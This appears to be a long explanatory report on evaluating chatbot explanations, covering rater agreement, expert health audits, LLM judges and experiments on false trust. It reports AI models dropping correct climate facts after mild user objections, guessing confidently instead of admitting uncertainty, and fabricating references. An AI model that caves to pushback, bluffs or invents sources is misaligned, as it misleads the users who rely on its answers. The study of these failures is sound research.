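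The expert score of 2.35 rests on only 20 ratings, four for each of five answers. Only three experts and four lay people rated all 20 dialogues, partly because some participants never saw the feature-importance charts. The significance tests treat every rating as independent, although each person gave many, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The instructions also defined "correctness" narrowly, telling raters to mark as incorrect anything that the information on the screen did not support, however plausible. A true remark about diabetes would have counted as a mistake if the screen did not mention it. Lay people could in principle have made the same check, so the experts probably did better because they knew how to read the material, not because they knew more about loans or diabetes.

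### How far raters agree

An average score is more informative if the raters behind it saw the same thing. Inter-rater agreement measures how far raters give the same item the same score, beyond what chance would produce. Feustel and colleagues used a common measure of it, Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, and negative when they agree less than that.

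The correction for chance matters most when nearly everything gets the same score. Suppose two raters each approve 90 of 100 explanations. If they picked at random, they would both approve about 81 and both reject about 1, so they would agree on about 82 and disagree on about 18. Alpha would then be about 0, despite 82% agreement. If they disagreed on 9, half as many as expected by chance, alpha would be about 0.5.

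Among the experts in Feustel and colleagues' study, agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.56 for usefulness, 0.47 for coherence and 0.34 for plausibility, but only 0.018 for factual correctness. The figures for lay people were similar, with 0.036 for factual correctness. All of these figures overstate agreement, because the researchers calculated them from the three people in each group who agreed most.

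A standard formula in psychological testing, named after Spearman and Brown, gives a rough idea of what this means in practice. If α is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is

kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

Five experts would be enough to raise the reliability of a coherence score, which has an alpha of 0.47, to about 0.8. Correctness has an alpha of only 0.018, so reaching the same reliability would take about 220 experts, more than most evaluators could recruit or pay.

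The experts' low agreement doesn't prove that they were guessing, because they gave almost all the templates high marks for correctness. When items hardly differ, small differences between raters account for most of the variation, and alpha drops. Agreement on correctness was highest for feature importance, at 0.295, where the model had made obvious mistakes, and was below zero for the other three kinds of explanation. The experts may have been able to spot a bar read backwards but unable to agree on whether a loose paraphrase deserved a 3 or a 5. A difference between their average scores for templates and model answers can still be real, since averaging more than a hundred ratings cancels much of the noise, but their rating of any single answer is much less reliable.

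High agreement among raters is evidence of accuracy only if the raters could have found a mistake in the explanation. A panel of the Harvard seniors in *A Private Universe* would have agreed strongly, and wrongly, that Earth's changing distance from the sun causes the seasons.

### Separating style from correctness

In Feustel and colleagues' experiment, the awkward answers were usually right and the fluent ones were sometimes wrong, so nobody can tell how much of a rating is due to style and how much to content. Separating the two requires four versions of each answer: fluent and right, fluent and wrong, awkward and right, and awkward and wrong. Weisberg and colleagues used this design, but varied whether the explanations included neuroscience instead of varying their style.

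McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a study in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether a conversational chatbot makes people more likely to trust misinformation. It did, even when the information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". They think a conversational manner weakens people's usual belief that machines lack intuition and judgment. Sundar adds that a reply to a person's own question seems tailored to them. If so, ratings of a printed answer may understate how convincing the same answer would be in a chat. Tools for checking the information made users more sceptical.

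Scepticism alone doesn't help much, as in the example of the suspicious reader, unless people doubt wrong answers more than right ones. A tool that lets them check a claim could help them do this, because it gives them information they did not have.

### Criteria that run together

Rating forms usually list several criteria, on the assumption that people can judge each one independently. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, found that evaluators often could not. Three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots in three rounds. They scored answers to ten prompts about real events against named criteria, then answers to seven everyday problems, and finally reported errors in answers to six misleading questions. They frequently mixed up correctness, relevance, bias, consistency and groundedness (whether an answer rests on real evidence). Their written reasons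 were often superficial and sometimes contradicted their scores. In the first round, they were sometimes dissatisfied with factually correct answers.

Some of the answers show why the criteria have to be rated separately. When the researchers asked about an "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels that had never taken place, Google's Gemini described it and listed its outcomes. It cited credible references, but they concerned the topics such a summit might have discussed. An evaluator could reasonably rate this fictional answer highly for relevance and source quality. LeChat, a French chatbot, answered a question about bus refunds with rules for flights. A reader might recognise those rules as genuine and approve the answer, even though it was no use to a bus passenger. Length can also mislead. Gemini's answer about bus passengers' rights ran to 1,551 words, compared with 386 for LeChat's, and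 Oliveira and colleagues thought the density of Gemini's long answers gave an illusion of validity.

They conclude that evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. This is plausible, but they changed the questions and the rating form in every round, so the study can't establish it. In the second round they removed the names of the criteria from the form and left only the questions, which might by itself have encouraged evaluators to merge the criteria. The three evaluators also belonged to the six-person research team, and their colleagues on the team decided when they had confused one criterion with another. The evaluators were academics in communication and technology, but they were probably lay people on transport law or the Portuguese health service.

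The lay raters in Feustel and colleagues' study seem to have only partly merged the four qualities they scored. The model's advantage was 1.37 points for coherence, 0.97 for plausibility and 1.44 for usefulness, but only 0.20 for correctness. If the raters had based all four scores on a single impression, the advantage would have been about the same on each. They could refer to written guidelines and worked examples throughout, which may have helped them judge correctness separately.

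### Whether an explanation suits its reader

Readers can also judge whether an explanation is written for the right level. For *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) assembled 13,392 "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer each at three levels, for readers with an elementary school, high school or graduate school education. For 400 of the questions, people acting as educators read the explanations without knowing the intended level and chose the level that seemed to fit. Three people judged each explanation, and the majority decided its level.

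Raters chose the intended level for about 50% of GPT-4's explanations, compared with 33% expected by chance and 79% for explanations that people had picked from the web. They judged most of GPT-4's explanations suitable for high school, regardless of the intended level.

This comparison favours the web. The researchers collected the web explanations themselves, for only 40 questions. They looked for graduate-level explanations in journals and research papers, and for elementary ones on a Reddit forum called "Explain Like I'm Five". Raters could easily recognise journal text as graduate-level. Two researchers searched separately and agreed on the best candidate, whereas GPT-4 had one attempt. The result shows that careful people with a search engine could find explanations whose level raters could recognise, and that GPT-4 often failed to produce them on request.

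GPT-4 wrote longer explanations with harder words for higher education levels, averaging 4.6 sentences for elementary school, 7.1 for high school and 8.5 for graduate school. Yet scores on standard readability formulas, which estimate the school grade a text requires, overlapped heavily between the levels. Joshi and colleagues found much the same with three smaller models.

In a separate experiment, people judged how well explanations suited them by rating whether each one gave them new information and connected with what they already knew. GPT-4's explanations suited them about 20% less well than those from the web, and the gap was widest for people with a high school or graduate education. These ratings are a better test of fit because the raters did not have to imagine another reader.

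Every participant was an adult, however, including those who represented the elementary level. An adult who left school early has decades of experience that a nine-year-old lacks, so the results can't replace ratings from children or teenagers. The study used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the 50% figure can't be assumed to hold for current chatbots. Evaluators can run the same blind matching on any new model, but it will not catch false explanations. For example, the false claim that Earth's changing distance from the sun causes the seasons would probably pass as a perfect fit for elementary school.

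### What a rating can measure

Ratings most directly measure preference, since only readers can report which of two answers they would rather have. Ratings are also reasonable evidence of clarity, on which Feustel and colleagues' raters agreed moderately well, and of how well an explanation suits its intended audience, if the raters resemble that audience.

The ratings are poor evidence of belief because none of these researchers compared what people believed before and after reading the explanations. Väth and colleagues mention a 2021 experiment by Silas and colleagues that came closer to measuring persuasion. It examined how irrelevant neuroscience in explanations affected people's intention to be vaccinated against COVID-19.

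Learning is even harder to judge from a rating, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work (the illusion of explanatory depth). Feustel and colleagues measured usefulness by asking whether an explanation "helps you better understand the AI's decision". A researcher could instead show people a new loan applicant and ask them to predict the program's decision. Those who understood which facts drove the first decision should do better than those who only enjoyed reading about it.

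The qualities that raise lay ratings often have no bearing on whether an explanation is true. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists several from earlier research. People prefer explanations that are longer, include more causes, or give the phenomenon a name, even if the name explains nothing. They also favour explanations that appeal to a purpose where none exists, as in nature.

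Experts' ratings are better evidence of truth, but a score from 1 to 5 for a whole answer leaves out much of what an expert knows. One expert may give a 3 because of a single serious error and another because of several vague phrases. Feustel and colleagues suggest trying yes-or-no judgments of correctness. Having experts judge each claim separately, as some expert-only audits do, would help more, because a colleague can check an expert's judgment that a particular sentence is false.

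## Accuracy checks by experts and by automated judges

An expert audit is meant to keep the detail that a single score loses. Experts check a set of answers using rules they agreed on beforehand and record what is wrong.

### How an expert audit works

The questions auditors choose can change the result more than anything they do later. If they collect questions that users really asked, their error rate estimates how often users get a wrong answer. Writing questions to make the chatbot fail will reveal its weak points, but the error rate will overstate how often ordinary users get wrong answers.

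Many auditors then hide which chatbot wrote each answer, so that a rater's opinion of a company can't affect the score. For *Dr. Google to Dr. ChatGPT*, three investigators scored four chatbots' answers about appendicitis without knowing which chatbot had written each one. Their rubric was a version of DISCERN, a checklist for written health information, with 16 criteria worth 1 to 5 points each. Inter-rater agreement was between 0.72 and 0.81, far higher than among Feustel and colleagues' experts for factual correctness. A total of 16 scores is steadier than a single score, and raters can easily agree on some criteria, such as whether an answer names its sources.

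Agreement on a rubric is only as useful as the rubric's criteria. *Evaluation of the performance of large language models* applied a related checklist, DISCERN-AI, to answers about multiple sclerosis. The checklist's criteria cover relevance, sources, dates, balance, further reading and stated uncertainty. Google's Gemini met them all and earned a "high" rating for overall quality. A false answer could earn the same rating, because none of the criteria concerns accuracy.

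Raters can mark a whole answer or each claim in it, and the two methods can give very different figures for the same chatbot. Suppose each claim has a 98% chance of being right and a typical answer contains ten claims. If errors are independent, the chance that such an answer has no errors is 0.98^10, or about 82%. An audit of claims could therefore report 98% accuracy, while an audit of whole answers could report that 18% contain a mistake. Marking each claim also shows where the mistake is, but it counts a wrong date as much as a wrong dose unless raters also grade how much harm each error could do.

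Auditors also need a rule for disagreements. Suppose each of two experts notices 80% of the false claims and wrongly objects to 10% of the true ones, and that they err independently. If one objection is enough to fail a claim, the pair catch 96% of the false claims but also fail 19% of the true ones. If both have to object, they fail only 1% of the true claims but catch just 64% of the false ones. Auditors can avoid this trade-off by having the experts discuss the claim or by asking a third expert. Discussion can bring out evidence that one expert missed, but sometimes the more stubborn expert prevails.

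### Audits of health answers

Tiller et al. (*BMJ Open*, April 2026) asked each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions, ten in each of five fields prone to misinformation: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts per field rated the answers and classed 49.6% as problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly).

According to BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead lay people to an ineffective treatment, or to harm, if followed without professional guidance. Raters also considered whether an answer was complete and whether it gave unscientific claims as much weight as scientific ones. The researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and acknowledge that this may have overstated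 the problem. The proportion rated problematic is therefore not the share of chatbots' health answers that are false. The researchers also ran the tests in February 2025, 14 months before publication, so the results describe old models.

In the study, open-ended prompts produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, and closed prompts, which often had a single correct answer, produced the other nine. A test with only closed questions would have missed most of the worst answers, and people who want an explanation usually ask open questions. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance, but they wrote confidently throughout and refused only two of the 250 questions.

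Other audits have found fewer problems. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites Draelos and colleagues' study of patients' requests for medical advice, in which the share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. In November 2026, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* covered newer models' answers about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but none gave potentially harmful advice.

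The auditors found no inaccurate statements from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, but each gave only 11 answers. A chatbot that makes a mistake in 24% of its answers still has about a 5% chance of giving 11 answers without one, so an audit this small can't show that a chatbot rarely makes mistakes.

Accuracy and safety can also diverge. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* examined 290 answers about vegetarian and vegan diets and found that they were broadly useful, but that all five chatbots produced potentially harmful content. The paper warns against reducing performance to one overall score and argues that it matters most whether a chatbot recognises when an ordinary question about food has become a medical one.

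Rubrics can also reward fabricated references. In the rosacea study, ChatGPT-5.2 fabricated between 18.2% and 50.0% of its references, and DeepSeek-V3.2 fabricated between 10.0% and 58.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, so a rater who gives points for listing sources without looking them up would prefer the other two chatbots.

### Marks out of ten in physics

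Experts seem to agree more easily about very bad answers than about fairly good ones. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) had two physicists mark answers about gravitational waves and the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. The physicists mostly gave the standard version of ChatGPT 5.1 between 6 and 10 out of 10, but both gave close to zero to versions set up to rely on fringe papers.

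One question was whether a deeper law of physics can explain the fine-structure constant. The experts answered that nobody knows yet. ChatGPT answered, in summary, that physicists have not explained it but can likely derive it from a deeper theory. One physicist gave ChatGPT's answer a 6 and the other gave it a 10. Perhaps the stricter one objected to "likely", but we can't tell from the score, because under the marking scheme a middling score could mean an omission, loose wording, or correct statements with a wrong interpretation.

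The physicists co-authored the paper and set the questions, so they could probably recognise a fringe answer at once. That hardly matters when an answer is plainly wrong, but it is a reason not to give much weight to the difference between a 7 and a 9. Collins and colleagues also assume that the fringe answers would convince non-specialists. They may well be right, since the answers were fluent and detailed, but they did not test this on lay readers.

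Another test in the paper illustrates how narrow the necessary expertise can be. Collins, who isn't a physicist but has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave researchers, asked several models to write up an invented discovery: a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling into a black hole of 1,000. Only one or two of the models noticed that neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that LIGO, the detector named in the request, could not have identified such a system because the signal's frequency would be too low. Many physicists in other fields might have missed this too.

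An audit of a general-purpose chatbot would therefore need different specialists for almost every topic, which is expensive. If both of Tiller et al.'s experts in each field rated every answer, the study needed 500 ratings to cover 50 questions, and evaluating a new version of a chatbot would take another 100.

### Climate questions with an answer key

If experts settle the right answers once and evaluators reuse them as an answer key, the same amount of expert work can cover more evaluations. University College London used this method in *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a November 2026 report for UNESCO.

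Valori's *Can we trust AI on climate information?* reports that current models were 88% to 96% accurate on established facts, such as the causes of climate change, but 71% to 77% accurate when deciding whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), models were right 72% to 89% of the time about whether a single policy, such as a ban on building nuclear power stations, would increase or reduce warming.

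The AI models failed on questions that combined two policies. TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* gives an accuracy of 33.8%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. The answer key came from a climate simulation called En-ROADS, so a "correct" answer is one that matches the simulation. Maria Perez-Ortiz, the senior researcher, warned that a model's skill at explaining science can give a misleading impression of its other abilities.

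The researchers also argued with 15 of the models. Accuracy was the same whether the user claimed to be a climate scientist, a policy adviser or a sceptic. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* reports that repeated objections lowered accuracy by 31 to 35 percentage points, and that when a model switched to a wrong answer, it did so at the first mild objection, such as "I don't think that's right", in eight cases out of ten.

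Some coverage misreported this last figure. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* reported that the models moved away from correct facts eight times out of ten when users mildly disagreed. If the models had started at about 90% accuracy and lost eight in ten of their correct answers, accuracy would have fallen by 72 points, about twice the drop the researchers measured.

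Even the smaller drop is serious, and auditors who ask each question only once would miss it. Users who already hold the misconception are the most likely to object to a correct explanation, and therefore the most likely to persuade the chatbot to abandon it.

Accuracy also varied by language, averaging 88.6% in English but 78.3% in Swahili. The same model answered nearly half of the questions differently depending on the language. An English-only audit may therefore overstate accuracy for people who use other languages.

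### Why the scoring of guesses matters

A model that gets 90% of questions right may have admitted that it didn't know the rest, or it may have made up answers. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, measures how often a model guesses on the questions it doesn't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

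These are not overall error rates, since they leave out the questions a model got right. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first has a guessing rate of 59%, so it gives about 24 wrong answers and declines to answer 16 questions. The second has a rate of 4%, so it gives about 2 wrong answers and declines 38. If a user accepts every answer, false trust is about 28% with the first model and under 3% with the second, even though both score 60%.

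A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply can't tell these models apart. It even favours the one that guesses more, because some guesses will be lucky. If a model has a probability p of guessing right, a guess is worth p points on average, while "I don't know" is worth nothing. Taking off k points for each wrong answer changes the average value of a guess to

p − k(1 − p)

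This is above zero only if p is greater than k / (1 + k). With a penalty of one point, a model gains by guessing only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With three points, the threshold is 75%. Whoever sets the penalty has to decide how bad a confident error is compared with an unhelpful reply, and should set it higher for questions about drug doses than for a pub quiz.

### Rubrics for each question

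An explanation can be good or bad in more ways than a quiz answer. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, deals with this by giving each of 5,000 health conversations its own rubric. Physicians wrote criteria for what a reply should or shouldn't contain, and gave each one between −10 and +10 points. A reply's score is

points earned / total of the positive points available

Suppose someone with a cold asks whether to take leftover antibiotics. A physician might give a reply 7 points for explaining that antibiotics don't work on viruses, 5 for listing symptoms that need a doctor and 3 for asking about other medicines, and take off 8 for encouraging the person to take the antibiotics. A reply with the explanation and the list of symptoms scores 12 out of 15, or 80%. If it also says that taking the tablets "just in case" is fine, it scores 4 out of 15, or 27%.

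This is a big improvement on a general checklist, because a dangerous mistake can cancel out a lot of good content. But the rubric rewards completeness, so a longer reply has more chances to earn points. The rubric also covers only the errors that physicians thought of. If the reply claimed that antibiotics never expire, it would keep its 80% unless a criterion covered expiry dates.

Physicians can't read every reply that every new model gives to thousands of questions, so a language model checks the replies against the physicians' criteria. This task is fairly narrow. It is easier to judge whether a reply mentions viruses, for example, than whether the whole reply is correct.

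### When a language model is the judge

Evaluators often give the broader task to a language model too. An LLM judge is cheap and can score thousands of answers overnight, but like a lay reader, it may rate a convincing explanation highly even when the explanation is inaccurate.

In October 2026, Cai, Wang and colleagues tested how explanations affect the judgments of 14 models that can process both images and text (*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, 2026). Each model saw an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question and a proposed answer, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. The main set contained 84 right answers and 96 wrong ones. The researchers kept the answers the same but changed the explanations that came with them. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the average rejection rates they report.

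| What the judge saw | Accepts if right | Accepts if wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 76.7% | 57.6% | 1.33 |
| With a plain explanation | 87.4% | 70.3% | 1.24 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 88.3% | 71.4% | 1.24 |
| With a deliberately persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% | 1.25 |

Explanations made the judges more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, but not clearly better or worse at telling them apart. The share of wrong answers they rejected fell by 12.7 points with a plain explanation and by 13.8 points with step-by-step reasoning. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges also accepted more of the right answers. An evaluator who checked only overall accuracy would have concluded that explanations did almost no harm.

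The effect was strong enough to reverse confident verdicts. When a judge had rated a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time when it came with an explanation. Adding persuasion techniques to a plain justification did not increase acceptance on average. The judges were responding to reasons that seemed to support the answer rather than to extra text, since generic filler made them slightly more likely to reject an answer and an explanation taken from another question made them much more likely to reject it.

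Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more of the wrong answers when they saw an explanation, but open-source judges rejected fewer, with an average drop of about 20 points. Telling judges to be careful or having them solve the problem first gave limited and inconsistent protection. A practical alternative is for the judge to assess the answer before seeing the explanation, but this works only when the two can be separated. They can't be separated for a question such as why summer is warm, because the answer is itself an explanation.

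In *Quality Without Usefulness* (May 2026), Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues asked whether explanations that score well also help their readers. In earlier research, explanations of this kind had scored 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. The new study used two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as readers in place of human non-experts. They made 2,730 judgments about a program's forecasts of one household's electricity use.

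Lukassen and colleagues report that the explanations didn't improve accuracy on any of the five tasks and seemed to make the models worse at flagging forecasts based on abnormal data. They also report that the explanations raised the models' stated confidence, as did text with no useful content.

One task makes the result look less decisive. The models had to say whether a forecast was off by less than 5%, by 5% to 15%, by 15% to 30%, or by more. They were right 41.7% of the time with the program's figures alone and 39.2% when they also had the explanation, but the difference could be due to chance. Because 29 of the 60 forecasts were off by 5% to 15%, a reader who always chose that answer would have been right 48% of the time. The models did worse than that with or without the explanation, which suggests they couldn't do the task from the information they had. The explanation raised their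 confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5, which could also be due to chance. The study is a good reason to test usefulness separately from quality, but it can't establish how people would respond.

### Readability formulas

Neither a physicist nor an LLM judge can report whether a lay reader understood an answer. Many auditors try to fill this gap with a readability formula. A common one is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level:

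0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

In the wrist injury study, ChatGPT 5.5's answers were at about a grade 8 reading level and Gemini 3.5 Flash's at about grade 11, above the target of grade 6. Tiller et al. used a related formula and found every chatbot's answers difficult, at about a college reading level. These results are useful warnings because many patients would struggle with such long words and sentences.

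A good grade is much less informative. Changing "nearest" to "farthest" in "The Earth is nearest the Sun in January" makes the sentence false but doesn't change its grade. The formula also doesn't measure whether readers know a word, so "flux" counts as easier than "banana".

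## Experiments with right and wrong AI answers

People's ratings of an explanation are a poor measure of whether it would lead them to accept a mistake. Researchers can test this directly by showing people a mix of right and wrong answers from an AI and recording which ones they accept.

### How the experiments work

Most of these studies follow the same steps.

1. The researchers choose questions with known answers and collect an AI model's right and wrong replies.
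2. They divide participants into groups at random. One group sees only the AI's answer, and the others also see some kind of explanation.
3. Each participant accepts or rejects the answer, or gives an answer of their own after seeing the AI's.
4. The researchers compare how often each group went along with right answers and with wrong ones.

Participants should know enough to follow the explanation but not enough to solve the problem themselves. People who can solve it don't need the explanation, so their verdicts reveal little about its effect.

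Two measures summarise the results:

discrimination = (right answers accepted / all right answers) − (wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers)

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

Suppose someone sees 20 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and accepts 15 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones. They accepted 75% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones, so their discrimination is 30 percentage points. Of the 24 answers they accepted, 9 were wrong, so their false trust is 37.5%.

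Discrimination is zero for someone who accepts every answer and, on average, for someone who flips a coin. False trust also depends on how many of the answers were wrong. With 180 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the same person's false trust would be only about 6%.

When half the answers are right, the share of verdicts a person gets right is 50% plus half their discrimination, so the person in the example would be correct 65% of the time.

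### Exam problems in science and mathematics

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They recruited participants online who had graduated from high school and studied these subjects but would struggle with problems this hard. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from the AI model DeepSeek R1, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right, so they had a reason to think about the answers.

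Five groups of 25 people took part. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw the model's raw reasoning, the text it generates while working towards an answer, and the third saw the answer with a short summary of that reasoning. The fourth saw the answer with an explanation in its favour, written afterwards by a different model. The fifth saw the answer with explanations by that second model both for and against it.

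The discrimination figures below come from subtracting one acceptance rate from the other.

| What participants saw | Accepted if right | Accepted if wrong | Discrimination (points) | False trust | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% | 56.2% |
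| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% | 60.4% |

(The last column doesn't quite match the others, apparently because the paper counts slightly different sets of participants in different tables.)

Palod and colleagues call the raw reasoning and the explanations in favour "persuasive but not informative". They conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

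The study's own figures suggest that the explanations informed people as well as persuading them. An explanation that persuaded without informing would raise acceptance of right and wrong answers by about the same amount. The explanation in favour raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8. The raw reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and hardly changed acceptance of wrong ones. Every kind of explanation more than doubled discrimination between right and wrong answers and lowered false trust.

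Palod and colleagues note that false trust was highest when participants saw only the answer. They suggest that participants knew too little to tell a right answer from a wrong one from the answer alone. But if participants could tell the difference once they had an explanation, the explanation informed them.

The opposite conclusion is also uncertain. The results tables include no significance tests, and the groups were small. By a rough calculation that treats every verdict as independent, showing the raw reasoning improved discrimination by about 15 points over showing the answer alone, give or take 19, so the true improvement could be zero. The estimate for the arguments for and against has a similar margin of error. Chance could also easily explain the 3.8-point rise in acceptance of wrong answers. The study therefore doesn't show whether these explanations inform people, but even its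 most successful group accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

### Which explanations people found helpful

After each verdict, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the explanations in favour but only 56.5% of the raw reasoning. If the question measured faithfulness, the raw reasoning should have scored higher. A different model from the one that solved the problem wrote the explanations in favour, after being told only to argue that the answer was correct.

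Palod and colleagues report that people accepted 86.7% of the answers whose raw reasoning they had called helpful, and 35.6% of the rest. The paper's other figures imply that people were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when they found the reasoning helpful. In those cases they accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, a difference of only 5 points. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted about 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones, a difference of about 30 points.

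Participants rated helpfulness after giving their verdict, and those who had just accepted an answer may have been readier to call the reasoning helpful. The figures therefore don't show that finding the reasoning helpful made people less careful. They are still a warning for developers who choose between explanations by asking users which ones helped, because these participants would have chosen the explanation in favour, which had lower discrimination than the raw reasoning.

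### Moles and melanomas

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment on medical diagnosis, reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the paper on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI. The figures here come from the preprint, and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main results for the published version.

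In the part of the study for lay people, 623 participants decided whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or an ordinary mole. After reading a short tutorial on the warning signs, each person judged 12 images both with and without help from an AI program, which classified ten correctly and two incorrectly.

Everyone saw the program's prediction and its confidence level. Some groups also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the prediction, others similar images with the same diagnosis, and others a short explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images. The table gives the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, compared with their accuracy without the AI.

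| Help from the AI | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These figures also show how often people agreed with the AI, because there were only two possible diagnoses and anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation made people agree with the AI 4.8 points more often when it was right and 6.5 points more often when it was wrong. Discrimination therefore fell slightly, by 1.7 points. This result fits the description "persuasive but not informative" much better than the results on the exam problems do.

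Neither the 4.8 points nor the 6.5 points is statistically significant individually (p = 0.18 and p = 0.11). Their sum, which measures how much more strongly accuracy depended on whether the AI was right when people saw explanations, is significant (p = 0.03). The experiment is therefore good evidence that written explanations make lay people defer to an AI, but it gives only a rough idea of how much accuracy they gain or lose as a result.

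### How a true observation can mislead

Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V each image with the other program's diagnosis and told it to explain the reason for that diagnosis to a lay person, listing only criteria it was certain of. GPT-4V therefore argued for the diagnosis even when it was wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions may have made GPT-4V sound more confident.

The explanations rarely contained invented details. In one case, the program mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that the mole's two halves differed in shape. Asymmetry is a warning sign, and participants could see it in the photograph, but they had no way of knowing how often harmless moles are asymmetrical too. A lay reader could confirm every observation in such an explanation and still reach the wrong conclusion.

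Mathematics is different because an argument for a wrong answer has to contain a false step. Someone who remembers school algebra might find it. This might explain why explanations seemed to help more with the exam problems, though the exam study was too small to be sure they helped at all.

Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a report from MIT, that lay people found explanations more persuasive when they were vague or generic. The closest result in the preprint is narrower. Three dermatologists scored the explanations for correctness and informativeness. Among the low-scoring explanations, written ones improved accuracy by about 9 points more than similar images and 11 points more than heat maps, but only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, poor explanations of all three kinds had similar effects. So people seem readier to follow a poor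 explanation in words than a poor one in pictures, but this doesn't establish that they prefer a vague sentence to a precise one.

DHInsights goes further and calls the poor explanations "intentionally low quality". In fact Xu and colleagues used whatever GPT-4V wrote on its first attempt.

### When an explanation helps on average

The written explanation raised overall accuracy more than any other kind of help because the AI was right about ten images out of twelve. With a less accurate AI, it would have done harm. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right. Compared with the prediction alone, the explanation adds 4.8 points in those cases and costs 6.5 points in the rest, so it breaks even when

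4.8a = 6.5(1 − a)

a = 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5) ≈ 0.58

The explanation helps on average if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. At the 83.3% accuracy in the experiment, the explanation adds about 2.9 points.

An AI can pass this threshold and still be worse than no AI. By the same arithmetic, people do better with the prediction alone than with no AI only if the AI is right more than about 63% of the time (14.6 / 23.2). With the explanation added, the figure is about 61% (21.1 / 34.5). If the AI were right 60% of the time, people would do slightly better with the explanation than without it, but they would do best with no AI. These calculations also assume that people would trust a less accurate AI just as much, although they might notice its mistakes and become more cautious.

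An average gain can also hide serious harm, because it counts every mistake equally. Mistaking a harmless mole for a melanoma leads to an unnecessary trip to the doctor, but mistaking a melanoma for a mole may leave a cancer untreated. Across all four kinds of help, the improvement came almost entirely from fewer false alarms. The AI raised accuracy by 11.1 points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, a gain that could easily be chance.

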